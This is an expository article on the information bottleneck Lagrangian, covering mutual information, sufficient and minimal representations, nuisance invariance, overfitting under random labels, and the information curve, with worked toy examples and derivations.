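# The information bottleneck Lagrangian: trading sufficiency against minimality in learned representations

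## Representations, mutual information and overfitting

The information bottleneck is a principle from information theory for deciding what a summary of data should keep. If the goal is to predict a target Y from an input X, a good summary of X keeps whatever helps to predict Y and as little else as possible. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used speech as an illustration. A transcript contains orders of magnitude less information than the sound wave but preserves all the words. The same transcript would be a poor summary for recognising the speaker, because it omits the voice. Which information is relevant therefore depends on Y. The corresponding objective, the information bottleneck Lagrangian, is the sum of a measure of failed prediction and β times a measure of retained information. Machine learning researchers have used it to train neural networks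 and, more controversially, to explain why networks trained without it work as well as they do.

The idea of a summary that loses nothing relevant is much older than the information bottleneck. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, took the reduction of data to be the purpose of statistics, and called a statistic sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the unknown quantity. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had recommended the average absolute deviation for estimating the spread of a normal distribution. Hand (2015), in *From evidence to understanding*, recounts how Fisher showed that the average squared deviation already contains all the sample's information about the spread. Eddington's measure needs about 14 per cent more observations to do as well. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck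 Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, trace the optimisation problem behind the bottleneck to 1975, when Witsenhausen and Wyner used it as a tool for a different question. Tishby and colleagues gave it its present meaning in 1999, and early applications included clustering. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, then applied it to deep networks, treating each layer as a further summary of the input. By 2017 several groups had built the objective into training, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had argued that ordinary training compresses the input even without this objective, though counterexamples soon followed.

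### What a representation is

A representation Z of an input X is anything computed from X, possibly with added noise. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call it a stochastic function of X, which means that it is completely described by the encoder p(z|x), the probability of each value z when the input is x. The decoder predicts Y from Z.

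Every layer of a neural network is a representation in this sense. Tishby and Zaslavsky write the output of layer k as

h_k = σ(W_k h_{k−1} + b_k),

where h_{k−1} is the list of numbers coming out of the layer below (for the lowest layer, the input itself). The matrix W_k and the vector b_k contain the weights that training adjusts, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. Such a layer is deterministic: the same image always produces the same numbers. It becomes stochastic if one adds noise, or uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

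The noisy-bit example is a toy problem small enough to work out by hand. The input X consists of four independent fair bits. The target Y is a copy of the first bit, flipped with probability 0.1. The other three bits do not affect Y. Possible representations of X include X itself, the first bit alone, and a constant.

### Measuring information

The entropy of a variable is the average surprise of its outcomes,

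H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

The base of the logarithm determines the unit. Base 2 gives bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The natural logarithm gives nats, and one bit equals ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. The four fair bits in the example have 16 equally likely values, so H(X) = log₂ 16 = 4 bits, or about 2.77 nats.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about one variable that remains, on average, when one knows another:

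H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x,y) log p(y|x).

In the noisy-bit example, given any input, Y takes one value with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so H(Y|X) = 0.469 bits. No predictor can remove this label noise.

To compare two distributions one uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)],

where p is usually the truth and q a belief about it. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, gives the case of a card player who believes that the four suits are equally common in an endless deck, when in fact somebody has taken out all the black cards. The divergence is 0.69 nats, exactly one bit. It also measures how fast the evidence against the belief piles up: if the belief were true, 100 draws with this pattern would have a probability of around e^(−69), or 10^(−30). The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p and q agree. It is not a distance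 in the ordinary sense, since swapping p and q can change it. For the card player the swapped version is infinite.

Cross-entropy is the average surprise of someone who believes q while p is true:

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

Classification networks usually train on cross-entropy. In the noisy-bit example, a decoder that assigns probability 0.8 to the first bit's value, instead of the correct 0.9, has a cross-entropy of 0.522 bits. Label noise accounts for 0.469 bits of this, and the wrong probability for the other 0.053. A decoder that assigns 0.99 to the same value makes the same guesses, but its overconfidence raises the cross-entropy to 0.677 bits.

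Mutual information, finally, is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = KL(p(x,y) ‖ p(x)p(y)).

The second form compares the true joint distribution with the one X and Y would have if they were independent, so mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. It is also symmetric. In the example, Y on its own is a fair bit, so I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

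The bottleneck uses two such quantities. The complexity of a representation, I(X;Z), is the information it retains about the input, and its relevant information, I(Z;Y), is the information it retains about Y. In the example, a representation that keeps all four bits has a complexity of 4 bits and contains 0.531 bits of relevant information. Keeping only the first bit reduces the complexity to 1 bit without losing any relevant information, while keeping only the other three gives a complexity of 3 bits and no relevant information. Complexity can also be written as the average over inputs of KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z)), the divergence between the encoder's output distribution for one input and its average output distribution over all inputs, so it is zero for an encoder that ignores its input.

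Layers of real networks hold real numbers instead of bits. For continuous variables, differential entropy can be negative, and it changes with how the variable is parameterized. Mutual information has neither problem, which is one reason to state the theory in terms of it, although it can be infinite.

### Why processing cannot add information

The encoder works from X alone. Any connection between Z and Y must therefore run through X, and one writes the three variables as a chain, Y – X – Z. Tishby and colleagues stress that this is no modelling assumption about the data; it follows from how the summary comes about. The chain implies the data processing inequality,

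I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

A representation cannot carry more information about the target than the input does.

The proof takes a few lines. Chodrow counts in two ways the information that X and Z jointly hold about Y. Starting with X, the total is I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X), where the last term is what Z adds for someone who already knows X. Starting with Z, it is I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z). But Z adds nothing for someone who knows X, so I(Z;Y|X) = 0, and

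I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z).

The subtracted term is the relevant information that the encoder discards, and it is never negative. If the encoder in the noisy-bit example copies the first bit but makes an independent error one time in ten, Z and Y disagree 18 per cent of the time. I(Z;Y) then falls to 0.320 bits, so 0.211 bits of relevant information are lost.

In a network, the data processing inequality applies at each successive layer. Tishby and Zaslavsky point out that no later layer can recover information about Y that an earlier one has lost. Some modern networks, however, have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it. Achille and Soatto note that individual layers in these networks need not form a Markov chain, though the larger blocks still do.

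By the data processing inequality, no layer can carry more information about the label than the raw input does, but layers can make that information easier to use. A single sigmoid unit can separate two classes only with a flat boundary, and no flat boundary in pixel space separates images of cats from images of dogs. Layers can rearrange the information until a flat boundary is enough.

### Overfitting and the random-label experiment

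All the quantities above depend on the true joint distribution of X and Y, but a learner has only a training set S of n examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes overfitting as identifying patterns where there is only noise, and underfitting as missing patterns that are there. The usual measure of overfitting is the generalisation gap, which is the error on new data minus the error on the training set.

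Suppose the training set contains each of the 16 inputs of the noisy-bit example once. The rule "copy the first bit" gets a tenth of the labels wrong on average, both in the sample and on new data, so its average gap is zero. A lookup table that stores all 16 labels makes no training errors, but it also stores the flipped labels, so its error on new data averages 18 per cent. More data does not remove this gap in general. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that any model that fits noisy labels perfectly has a gap at least as large as the noise rate, whatever the sample size.

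Classical statistics ties the risk of overfitting to the richness of the class of models from which the learner chooses, and for neural networks richness grows with the number of weights. By this reasoning, an overparameterised network, one with more weights than training examples, should overfit badly. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this by training standard networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes with 50,000 training images, once with the true labels and once with random ones. With the same settings, training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor, although one would expect it to stall or slow down greatly because random labels leave nothing to learn. The accuracies below come from runs without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation (training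 on randomly altered copies of the images). Guessing would score 10 per cent.

| Network | Weights | True labels, training / test | Random labels, training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% / 85.75% | 100.0% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0% / 52.39% | 100.0% / 10.48% |
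| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

Inception has 33 weights per training image in both runs, but accuracy drops by 14 points between training and test in one and by 90 in the other. Because the architecture is the same, neither the number of weights nor any other property of the architecture alone can explain the difference. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and a thousand classes, a bigger Inception network still reproduced 95.20 per cent of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. For CIFAR10 as they cropped it, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

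Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment rules out the possibility that training reaches only a small and simple part of what the architecture can express. If the reachable models formed a simple class, training on random labels would have ended with many errors. They add that the number of parameters was never a reliable measure of richness. The family of curves sin(αx) has a single parameter, yet one can choose α to produce any desired labelling of a suitably chosen set of points, however large the set.

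The standard remedies for overfitting do not resolve the puzzle either. Weight decay and data augmentation together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, a useful gain, but small compared with the gap between true and random labels. Inception still fitted the random labels perfectly with weight decay. AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels, so a penalty can block memorisation in at least one standard network. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks fitted all of them, right and wrong, and the test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, which means the networks had learned the remaining signal as well as memorising the noise.

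As a model grows, its test error often falls, climbs to a peak around the size at which the model first fits the training set perfectly, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting, where a perfect fit does almost no harm, from tempered overfitting, which clearly hurts predictions, and catastrophic overfitting, which ruins them, as at the peak. Researchers have proved that a perfect fit can be nearly optimal in overparameterised linear regression under explicit conditions on the data. There is still no complete theory of double descent for deep nonlinear networks, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

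Information could provide the measure that parameter counts do not, because it can differ between two runs of the same network. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes has to store about 166,000 bits of label information; with true labels it may need far less. Tishby and Zaslavsky even argued that compression is necessary for generalisation. However, the 1999 bottleneck method takes the joint distribution of X and Y as given, and Tishby and colleagues explicitly set aside the problem of estimating it from a sample. Overfitting exists only because of that problem, so the 1999 formulation leaves open whether a learner that has only the sample can control overfitting by penalising retained information.

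## What makes a representation sufficient and what makes it minimal

A representation is sufficient when a predictor that sees only the representation can do as well as one that sees the whole input. Three equations express this condition:

- I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). The representation contains as much relevant information as the input.
- H(Y|Z) = H(Y|X). The only uncertainty left about the target is label noise.
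- I(X;Y|Z) = 0. For someone who knows Z, the input and the target are independent.

The first two are equivalent because I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), and H(Y) does not depend on the encoder. The third follows from the identity behind the data processing inequality, I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z).

The third form also determines which inputs an encoder can merge without losing sufficiency. Suppose the encoder can map the input x to z. Since the encoder uses only x, z adds no information about Y once x is known, so p(y|x,z) = p(y|x). If Z is sufficient, x adds no information about Y once z is known, so p(y|x,z) = p(y|z). Therefore p(y|x) = p(y|z), and any two inputs that can be mapped to the same z must have the same label probabilities.

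In the noisy-bit example, where Y copies the first of four fair bits with a 10 per cent chance of error, eight inputs give Y = 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other eight give it 0.1. A sufficient encoder may merge inputs within either group, but not across the two. The first bit is sufficient, alone or together with any of the others. The second bit plus a bit that records whether the first two agree is also sufficient, because together they determine the first bit, although the agreement bit alone contains no information about Y.

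### Fisher's sufficiency

Fisher defined sufficiency for an unknown parameter θ of a statistical model. For example, if a coin with probability θ of heads lands heads in seven of ten tosses, all 120 possible orders are equally likely, whatever θ is. The order is therefore useless for estimating θ, and the number of heads is a sufficient statistic. In general, a statistic t of the data x is sufficient if p(x|t) is the same for every θ. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (Cvitkovic and Koliander, 2019) gives the condition for a representation z in the same form, p(x|z,y) = p(x|z), with the target y in place of the parameter.

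Fisher's X is a whole sample, and with enough tosses one can determine θ as precisely as one likes. In the bottleneck, X is a single input and Y is its label, so label noise remains however good the representation is. Fisher's definition also needs no probabilities for θ, whereas the bottleneck starts from a joint distribution that includes the frequency of each label. For discrete labels, however, a sufficient representation remains sufficient if some labels become rarer, as long as the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. This is because the condition p(x|z,y) = p(x|z) only requires that, for a given z, the inputs have the same distribution whatever their label. For example, an encoder that is sufficient for telling cats from dogs in a balanced collection remains sufficient in one where cats are rare.

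### The minimal sufficient representation

The unprocessed input is always sufficient, so a representation can be sufficient without any compression. A sufficient representation is minimal if its complexity I(X;Z) is the lowest among all sufficient ones. A sufficient encoder may merge two inputs only if they have the same label probabilities, so the natural candidate for a minimal representation, T, merges every such pair. T maps each x to the list of probabilities p(y|x), one for each label.

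T is sufficient, because p(y|x) depends on x only through T. For discrete inputs, the proof that nothing sufficient is less complex goes as follows:

1. Let Z be any sufficient representation. All inputs that can produce a given z share the same p(y|x), so z determines T, and H(T|Z) = 0.
2. T is a function of X, so Z, X and T form a chain. By the data processing inequality, I(X;Z) ≥ I(T;Z).
3. I(T;Z) = H(T) − H(T|Z) = H(T). Hence I(X;Z) ≥ H(T).
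4. T has complexity exactly H(T), because it is a deterministic function of X. It therefore attains the minimum.

In the noisy-bit example, T has two equally likely values, so the minimum is 1 bit, and keeping the first bit achieves it. James, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2017) describe the same construction in *Trimming the Independent Fat* and note that the minimal sufficient statistic is unique apart from the names of its values, which do not affect mutual information. A stochastic encoder can also output the first bit together with an unrelated coin toss and still be minimal, since the toss contains no information about the input.

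The grouping is older than the bottleneck. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, found essentially the same grouping in the work of the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who had introduced it in the 1970s to analyse causation, and in their own theory of how processes store information about their past. They also point out that obtaining T requires maximising prediction before minimising complexity, because minimising complexity first gives a constant, which predicts nothing.

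In statistics textbooks, a sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. Cvitkovic and Koliander restate this in a way they find easier to understand, saying that a sufficient statistic is minimal if any further processing that cannot be undone loses information about Y. For deterministic functions of discrete variables, the statistics that meet these definitions are the sufficient statistics with the lowest I(X;Z). This equivalence fails for continuous inputs, because every continuous, non-constant function of X has infinite mutual information with X, so I(X;Z) cannot be used to rank such functions. Cvitkovic and Koliander also object that the textbook definition considers every conceivable function, including ones that no network could compute. They propose requiring only that a representation be minimal within a given class, such as the functions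 that a particular architecture can express.

How much T compresses the input depends on the data. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby write in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) that exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the normal and the Poisson. This claim is too strong for discrete X and Y, for which T always exists. Under some regularity conditions, though, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic whose number of components stays fixed as Fisher's sample grows. The corresponding difficulty for representations is that T may be no simpler than the input. If the probability of "cat" differs even slightly between every two photographs in a collection, a sufficient encoder cannot merge any of them, and the minimal sufficient representation has to identify each photograph. This is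 a strong practical reason to settle for approximate sufficiency.

### Why a minimal representation can hold more than I(X;Y)

The minimal representation in the noisy-bit example has a complexity of 1 bit but contains only 0.531 bits of relevant information. One might suspect that a cleverer encoder could remove the other 0.469 bits. None can. Splitting the entropy of T into what it shares with the label and what it does not gives

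H(T) = I(T;Y) + H(T|Y) = I(X;Y) + H(T|Y).

The surplus H(T|Y) is the uncertainty about T that remains when one knows the label. Someone who sees only Y = 1 can be 90 per cent sure that the first bit was 1, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The encoder cannot keep just the part of the first bit that agrees with the label, because it has no access to the label. Adding noise does not help either, because it also removes relevant information. The noisy copy of the first bit from the previous section has a complexity of 0.531 bits, but its relevant information falls to 0.320 bits.

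The surplus equals the label noise in this example only because the first bit and the label are both fair. In general it can be larger or smaller.

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, (a researcher at Google, not the statistician Fisher) nevertheless takes the absence of any surplus as the ideal. His "minimum necessary information" criterion asks for

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y).

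Removing relevant information from a sufficient and minimal representation would make the prediction worse, and any added complexity would be redundant. Fischer hypothesises that retaining more information than the prediction needs is a common cause of several weaknesses of trained networks, including overconfidence and the memorisation of random labels.

He acknowledges that the ideal point may be unreachable. The entropy formula above shows when. A representation at the ideal point is sufficient, so its complexity is at least I(X;Y) + H(T|Y). This can equal I(X;Y) only if H(T|Y) = 0, meaning that the label determines the list of label probabilities. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proves an equivalent condition for deterministic encoders and concludes that in two-class problems where the input is informative at all, the ideal point is reachable only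 if the labels are noiseless. Nikolaou's earlier papers defined an ideal model by the same three-way equality. He now replaces that definition with the minimal sufficient representation, which exists with or without noise.

Nikolaou states the condition in terms of Gács–Körner common information, the entropy of the most detailed variable that one can compute both from X alone and from Y alone. The ideal point requires this quantity to equal I(X;Y). *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) describes how to find the common variable using a graph with inputs on one side, labels on the other, and a line between each input and every label it can have. The common variable is the connected piece of the graph that contains the pair (x, y). In the noisy-bit example, every input can have either label, so the graph has only one piece and the common information is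 zero, although the mutual information is 0.531 bits.

A representation can reach the ideal point even when the labels are noisy. Suppose that half of all pictures show animals and half show vehicles. An annotator tosses a coin to label each animal "cat" or "dog", and labels each vehicle "car" or "truck" in the same way. The label noise is 1 bit and I(X;Y) is also 1 bit. A representation that records only "animal" or "vehicle" reaches the ideal point, because the label determines which of the two the picture shows. Fischer cites an upper bound on the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) that depends on the data distribution and is never greater than 1. He writes that the bound equals 1 only when the input determines the label. This condition is slightly too strict, since the ratio is 1 in this example even though the picture does not determine the label.

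Fischer argues that one can often come close in practice, because image collections usually give each distinct image a single label. In the population from which the images came, however, the same image may have different labels. Nikolaou observes that on a training set of distinct inputs, every classifier that reproduces all the labels satisfies the three-way equality exactly. The lookup table that memorised the 16 noisy labels in the previous section does too. The equality is informative about a representation only if we evaluate it on the true distribution.

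### Nuisances and invariance

Much of what a representation should discard is variation such as the lighting in a photograph, the position of the object, or the accent of a speaker. Achille and Soatto define a nuisance as a variable N that affects the input and is independent of the target, I(Y;N) = 0. A representation is invariant to N if I(Z;N) = 0. The three irrelevant bits in the noisy-bit example are nuisances, and the first bit is invariant to them.

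Achille and Soatto reject as too weak the perhaps more natural definition of a nuisance as a variable N that adds nothing about Y once the input is known, I(Y;N|X) = 0. If the input determines the label, every variable meets this condition, including the shape of the animal in a task about animals. But their own condition leaves out some variables that one would like to discard. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) discusses images labelled by the shape of the animal, in which the background correlates with the label but is independent of it given the shape. The minimal sufficient representation does not need to record the background separately. Yet the background is not a nuisance in Achille and Soatto's sense, because it correlates with the label, and a representation of the shape cannot be independent of it.

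For nuisances that do meet the definition, they prove that low complexity limits how much a representation can contain about them. If Z is sufficient, then

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y).

The proof takes four steps:

1. The encoder works from X alone, so Z depends on Y and N only through X. By the data processing inequality, I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(X;Z).
2. The information that Z contains about the pair splits into two parts, I(Z;Y,N) = I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N). Hence I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y|N).
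3. Because N is independent of Y, H(Y|N) = H(Y), and so I(Z;Y|N) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z,N). Knowing N as well as Z cannot increase the uncertainty about Y, so this is at least H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = I(Z;Y).
4. Z is sufficient, so I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Substituting this gives the result.

Only the last step uses sufficiency. Without that assumption, the same argument gives I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y) for any representation. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) proves this form of the bound for a pair of representations taken together. Both versions are useful in practice because they don't require anyone to list the nuisances beforehand. If I(X;Z) is only slightly larger than I(Z;Y), Z cannot contain much information about any of them.

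In the noisy-bit example, a representation that keeps all four bits has a bound of 4 − 0.531 = 3.469 bits, and it contains 3 bits about the three irrelevant ones. Achille and Soatto show that the bound is nearly tight for at least one nuisance. For a discrete target, one can always find a nuisance N that, together with Y, determines the input completely. For such an N, the first step of the proof is an equality, and

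I(Z;N) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) − ε, where ε = I(Z;Y|N) − I(X;Y).

The residual ε measures how much knowing the nuisance N improves the prediction of Y from Z. It is at least zero, by steps 3 and 4, and at most H(Y|X), because I(Z;Y|N) cannot exceed H(Y). If the input X determines the label Y, then ε is zero, and a sufficient representation is invariant to all nuisances exactly when it is minimal.

With label noise, strict invariance can fail even for a minimal representation. The noisy-bit data can be generated in reverse, starting with a fair bit Y as the label and using a random switch to set the first bit of the input. The switch copies Y with probability 0.8, sets the bit to 0 with probability 0.1, and sets it to 1 with probability 0.1, so the first bit agrees with Y 90 per cent of the time, as before. The switch is independent of Y, which makes it a nuisance, but the first bit depends on it.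 The switch's setting determines the first bit in a fifth of cases and gives no information about it in the rest, so knowing the setting reduces the uncertainty about the first bit from 1 bit to 0.8 bits. The minimal sufficient representation therefore contains 0.2 bits about a nuisance, and no sufficient representation can contain less, because all of them determine the first bit.

A weaker property, which Achille and Soatto call maximal insensitivity, still holds when labels are noisy. A sufficient representation Z is maximally insensitive to N if no other sufficient representation has a lower I(Z;N). Every sufficient Z determines T, so it contains at least as much information about N as T does. If Z is also minimal, it contains no information about the input beyond T, so it contains exactly as much about N. For discrete variables the converse also holds. If Z is not minimal, it contains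 information about the input that T does not, and one can always describe this extra part of the input as the effect of some nuisance.

Achille and Soatto suggest that one can generally ignore the residual, since label noise is usually zero or much smaller than I(X;Z). This is reasonable for a representation of a photograph that keeps thousands of bits, but less so close to the minimum. For the first bit in the noisy-bit example, the bound is 0.469 bits, and the residual accounts for 0.269 bits of that when the nuisance consists of the switch and the three irrelevant bits.

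*When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) uses minimality to test whether a group of neurons represents the probabilities relevant to a task. A "copycat" network that just passes on its input would pass a test of sufficiency, so the paper also requires the representation to be minimal. It treats this as a stricter check of invariance than testing known nuisances one at a time. Because the target is a probability distribution determined by the input, label noise does not interfere with the test.

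Networks can also gain invariance by stacking layers. Let Z₁ be one layer and Z₂ a later one that is still sufficient. Applying the proposition with Z₁ as the input gives I(Z₂;N) ≤ I(Z₁;Z₂) − I(X;Y), so a narrow or noisy connection between the layers limits how much information Z₂ can contain about any nuisance N. Achille and Soatto give pooling, which merges neighbouring units, and dropout as examples. They caution that this result does not justify adding layers indefinitely, because it assumes that the last layer is sufficient, which is harder to achieve in training as the network grows.

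### Sufficient for which loss?

So far, we have assumed a decoder that outputs probabilities. The lowest cross-entropy that any decoder can achieve from Z is H(Y|Z), so H(Y|Z) = H(Y|X) means that Z is good enough for cross-entropy, also called log-loss. Many applications need only a correct guess. Nikolaou therefore defines sufficiency separately for each loss, under which a representation is sufficient if some decoder of it does as well, on average, as the best predictor that sees the whole input. He proves that this holds exactly when the representation determines the best action. The lowest complexity of a sufficient representation is then the entropy of the best action. For log-loss, the best action is to report p(y|x), which gives back T. For classification error, the share of wrong guesses, it is to name the most likely class.

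His example shows how far the two can differ. The input consists of a number from 0 to 7 and 16 irrelevant bits, all independent and uniformly distributed, so it contains 3 + 16 = 19 bits. The label records whether the number is at least 4, but it is wrong with probability 0.2 if the number is even and 0.1 if it is odd. Knowing which half of the range the number falls in is enough to guess the label, but giving the right probabilities also requires knowing whether the number is even or odd.

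| Representation | Complexity | Excess for log-loss | Excess for classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 19 bits | 17 bits | 18 bits |
| The number | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Half of the range, and even or odd | 2 bits | none | 1 bit |
| Half of the range | 1 bit | not sufficient | none |

In the noisy-bit example the distinction disappears, because the error rate is the same for every input. One bit is enough for both losses.

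Other losses divide the inputs differently. Suppose that in Nikolaou's task missing a 1 incurs six times the loss of a false alarm. It is then best to answer 1 whenever its probability exceeds one in seven, which is true for every input except 1 and 3. The minimal representation separates these two inputs from the other six and has a complexity of 0.81 bits. Knowing which half of the range the input is in is enough to minimise the number of errors, but it is not sufficient for this loss.

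The bottleneck measures relevance by I(Z;Y), so it defines sufficiency in terms of log-loss, and a sufficient representation can include detail that a classifier never uses. In Nikolaou's task, the whole input contains 0.405 bits of relevant information, and knowing only which half of the range the number is in provides 0.390. Also recording whether the number is even or odd recovers the missing 0.014 bits but doubles the complexity from 1 bit to 2.

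## The Lagrangian and the curve of best trade-offs

Exact sufficiency can be a poor bargain, as the even-or-odd bit in Nikolaou's task shows. The bottleneck therefore asks for a chosen amount r of relevant information instead of all of it, and looks for the encoder that provides this amount with the least complexity:

minimise I(X;Z) subject to I(Z;Y) ≥ r.

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to move it into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ > 0 that penalises any shortfall:

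I(X;Z) + λ [r − I(Z;Y)].

The term λr is the same for every encoder. Dropping it leaves the function that Tishby and colleagues minimised in 1999,

I(X;Z) − λ I(Z;Y).

Dividing by λ and adding H(Y), which is also the same for every encoder, does not change which encoder is best. With β = 1/λ, the result is the information bottleneck Lagrangian in its price form,

H(Y|Z) + β I(X;Z).

The first term is the lowest cross-entropy that any decoder can reach from Z. The second adds β for each bit of complexity. In Nikolaou's task, if Z already encodes which half of the range the input is in, also encoding whether the input is even or odd improves the objective only if β is below 0.014.

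Tishby and colleagues write the multiplier λ as β. It is the reciprocal of the penalty weight on the information the encoder keeps, so the encoder keeps more as β rises and less as the penalty weight rises. A penalty weight of 0.55 corresponds to a β of about 1.8.

An encoder that minimises the Lagrangian also solves a constrained problem. Its representation Z has the lowest complexity of all representations with at least as much relevant information as Z. If one of them were less complex, it would give a lower value of the Lagrangian, so Z would not be the minimiser.

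### The information curve and its slope

For each level of complexity R, let F(R) be the maximum relevant information an encoder can attain with I(X;Z) ≤ R. The graph of F is the information curve. As Benger, Asoodeh and Chen (2023) summarise in *The Cardinality Bound on the Information Bottleneck Representations is Tight*, the curve is concave, starts at zero, rises until it reaches I(X;Y), and then stays flat. Because it is concave, each further bit of complexity adds at most as much relevant information as the one before.

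The curve is concave because any two encoders can be combined at random. A coin toss independent of the input selects the first encoder on heads and the second on tails, and the representation includes the result of the toss. The combination's complexity and relevant information are then averages of the two encoders' values, weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails. Varying the coin's bias gives every point on the line segment between the two encoders, so the curve can never dip below such a segment.

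Minimising H(Y|Z) + β I(X;Z) is the same as maximising I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z). On the curve this quantity equals F(R) − βR, and where F is smooth its maximum lies where

F′(R) = β.

β is therefore the slope of the curve at the chosen point, in bits of relevant information per bit of complexity. The best encoder adds detail as long as the next bit of complexity yields more than β bits of relevant information. Because F is concave, lowering β moves the solution along the curve towards more complexity.

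By the data processing inequality, relevant information can never exceed complexity. The curve's slope is therefore at most 1 everywhere, so Tishby and colleagues are incorrect in describing it as infinite at the origin. When the Lagrangian's weight on complexity is above 1, the best encoder ignores its input. For most data this already happens at some lower weight.

The curve need not be smooth. At a corner, a whole range of prices selects the same point. Along a straight stretch, all points tie at a single price, which causes trouble when the labels have no noise. One can still recover the complete curve from the Lagrangian. Let M(β) be the largest value of I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) at price β. The curve then lies on or below the straight line βR + M(β) for every β, and *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) gives the curve as the lowest of these lines at each R:

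F(R) = min over β of [βR + M(β)].

### Why β must approach zero without reaching it

At β = 0 the complexity term vanishes, leaving only H(Y|Z). Every sufficient representation then attains the minimum, H(Y|X). In the noisy-bit example, keeping only the first bit gives the same value as keeping all four, so minimizing the objective does not single out the simpler representation.

A small positive price breaks the tie. Let T again be the minimal sufficient representation, with complexity H(T), and let Z be the best representation at price β. Since Z does at least as well as T,

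H(Y|Z) + β I(X;Z) ≤ H(Y|X) + β H(T).

H(Y|Z) cannot be smaller than H(Y|X), so I(X;Z) cannot be larger than H(T), the complexity of the minimal sufficient representation. By the same inequality, the lost relevant information, H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X), is at most β H(T), so it disappears as β falls towards zero. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (Alomrani, 2021) states the same limit in the original convention, where the multiplier goes to infinity. Tishby and colleagues write that this limit pushes the encoder towards arbitrarily detailed representations, which is true only if the data have arbitrarily fine distinctions in p(y|x).

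### Which inputs share a code

Call the possible values of Z codes. To find the best encoder, one differentiates the objective with respect to p(z|x), subject to the condition that the probabilities for each input add up to 1. Written out, the two terms are

β I(X;Z) = β Σ p(x) p(z|x) ln [p(z|x)/p(z)],

H(Y|Z) = −Σ p(x) p(z|x) p(y|x) ln p(y|z).

Changing p(z|x) also changes p(z) and p(y|z), which are averages over the encoder. These indirect effects cancel:

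1. The derivative of the first term is β p(x) ln [p(z|x)/p(z)]. Differentiating p(z|x) ln p(z|x) produces an extra p(x), and the change in p(z) produces an equal amount with the opposite sign.
2. The derivative of the second term is −p(x) Σ_y p(y|x) ln p(y|z). The change in p(y|z) contributes nothing, because for each code the label probabilities must still add up to 1.
3. After division by p(x), the sum of the two must take the same value for every code that the input uses. Otherwise, moving a little probability from one code to another would lower the objective.
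4. Adding Σ_y p(y|x) ln p(y|x), which does not depend on the code, turns the second part into a Kullback–Leibler divergence. So β ln [p(z|x)/p(z)] + KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)) is the same for all codes.

Solving for the encoder gives

p(z|x) = p(z) exp[−KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|z))/β] / N(x),

where N(x) makes the probabilities for input x add up to 1, and the divergence is in nats.

An input tends to receive codes whose label probabilities resemble its own. Two inputs with the same p(y|x) receive every code with the same probability, however different they look. The multiplier β determines how strict the matching is. When β is small, a slightly worse match makes a code much less likely, so each input almost always receives the code that fits it best. When β is large, the match hardly matters, and all inputs receive the codes with nearly the same probabilities.

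The formula is not yet a solution, because p(z) and p(y|z) on the right-hand side depend on the encoder on the left:

p(z) = Σ_x p(x) p(z|x),

p(y|z) = Σ_x p(y|x) p(x|z).

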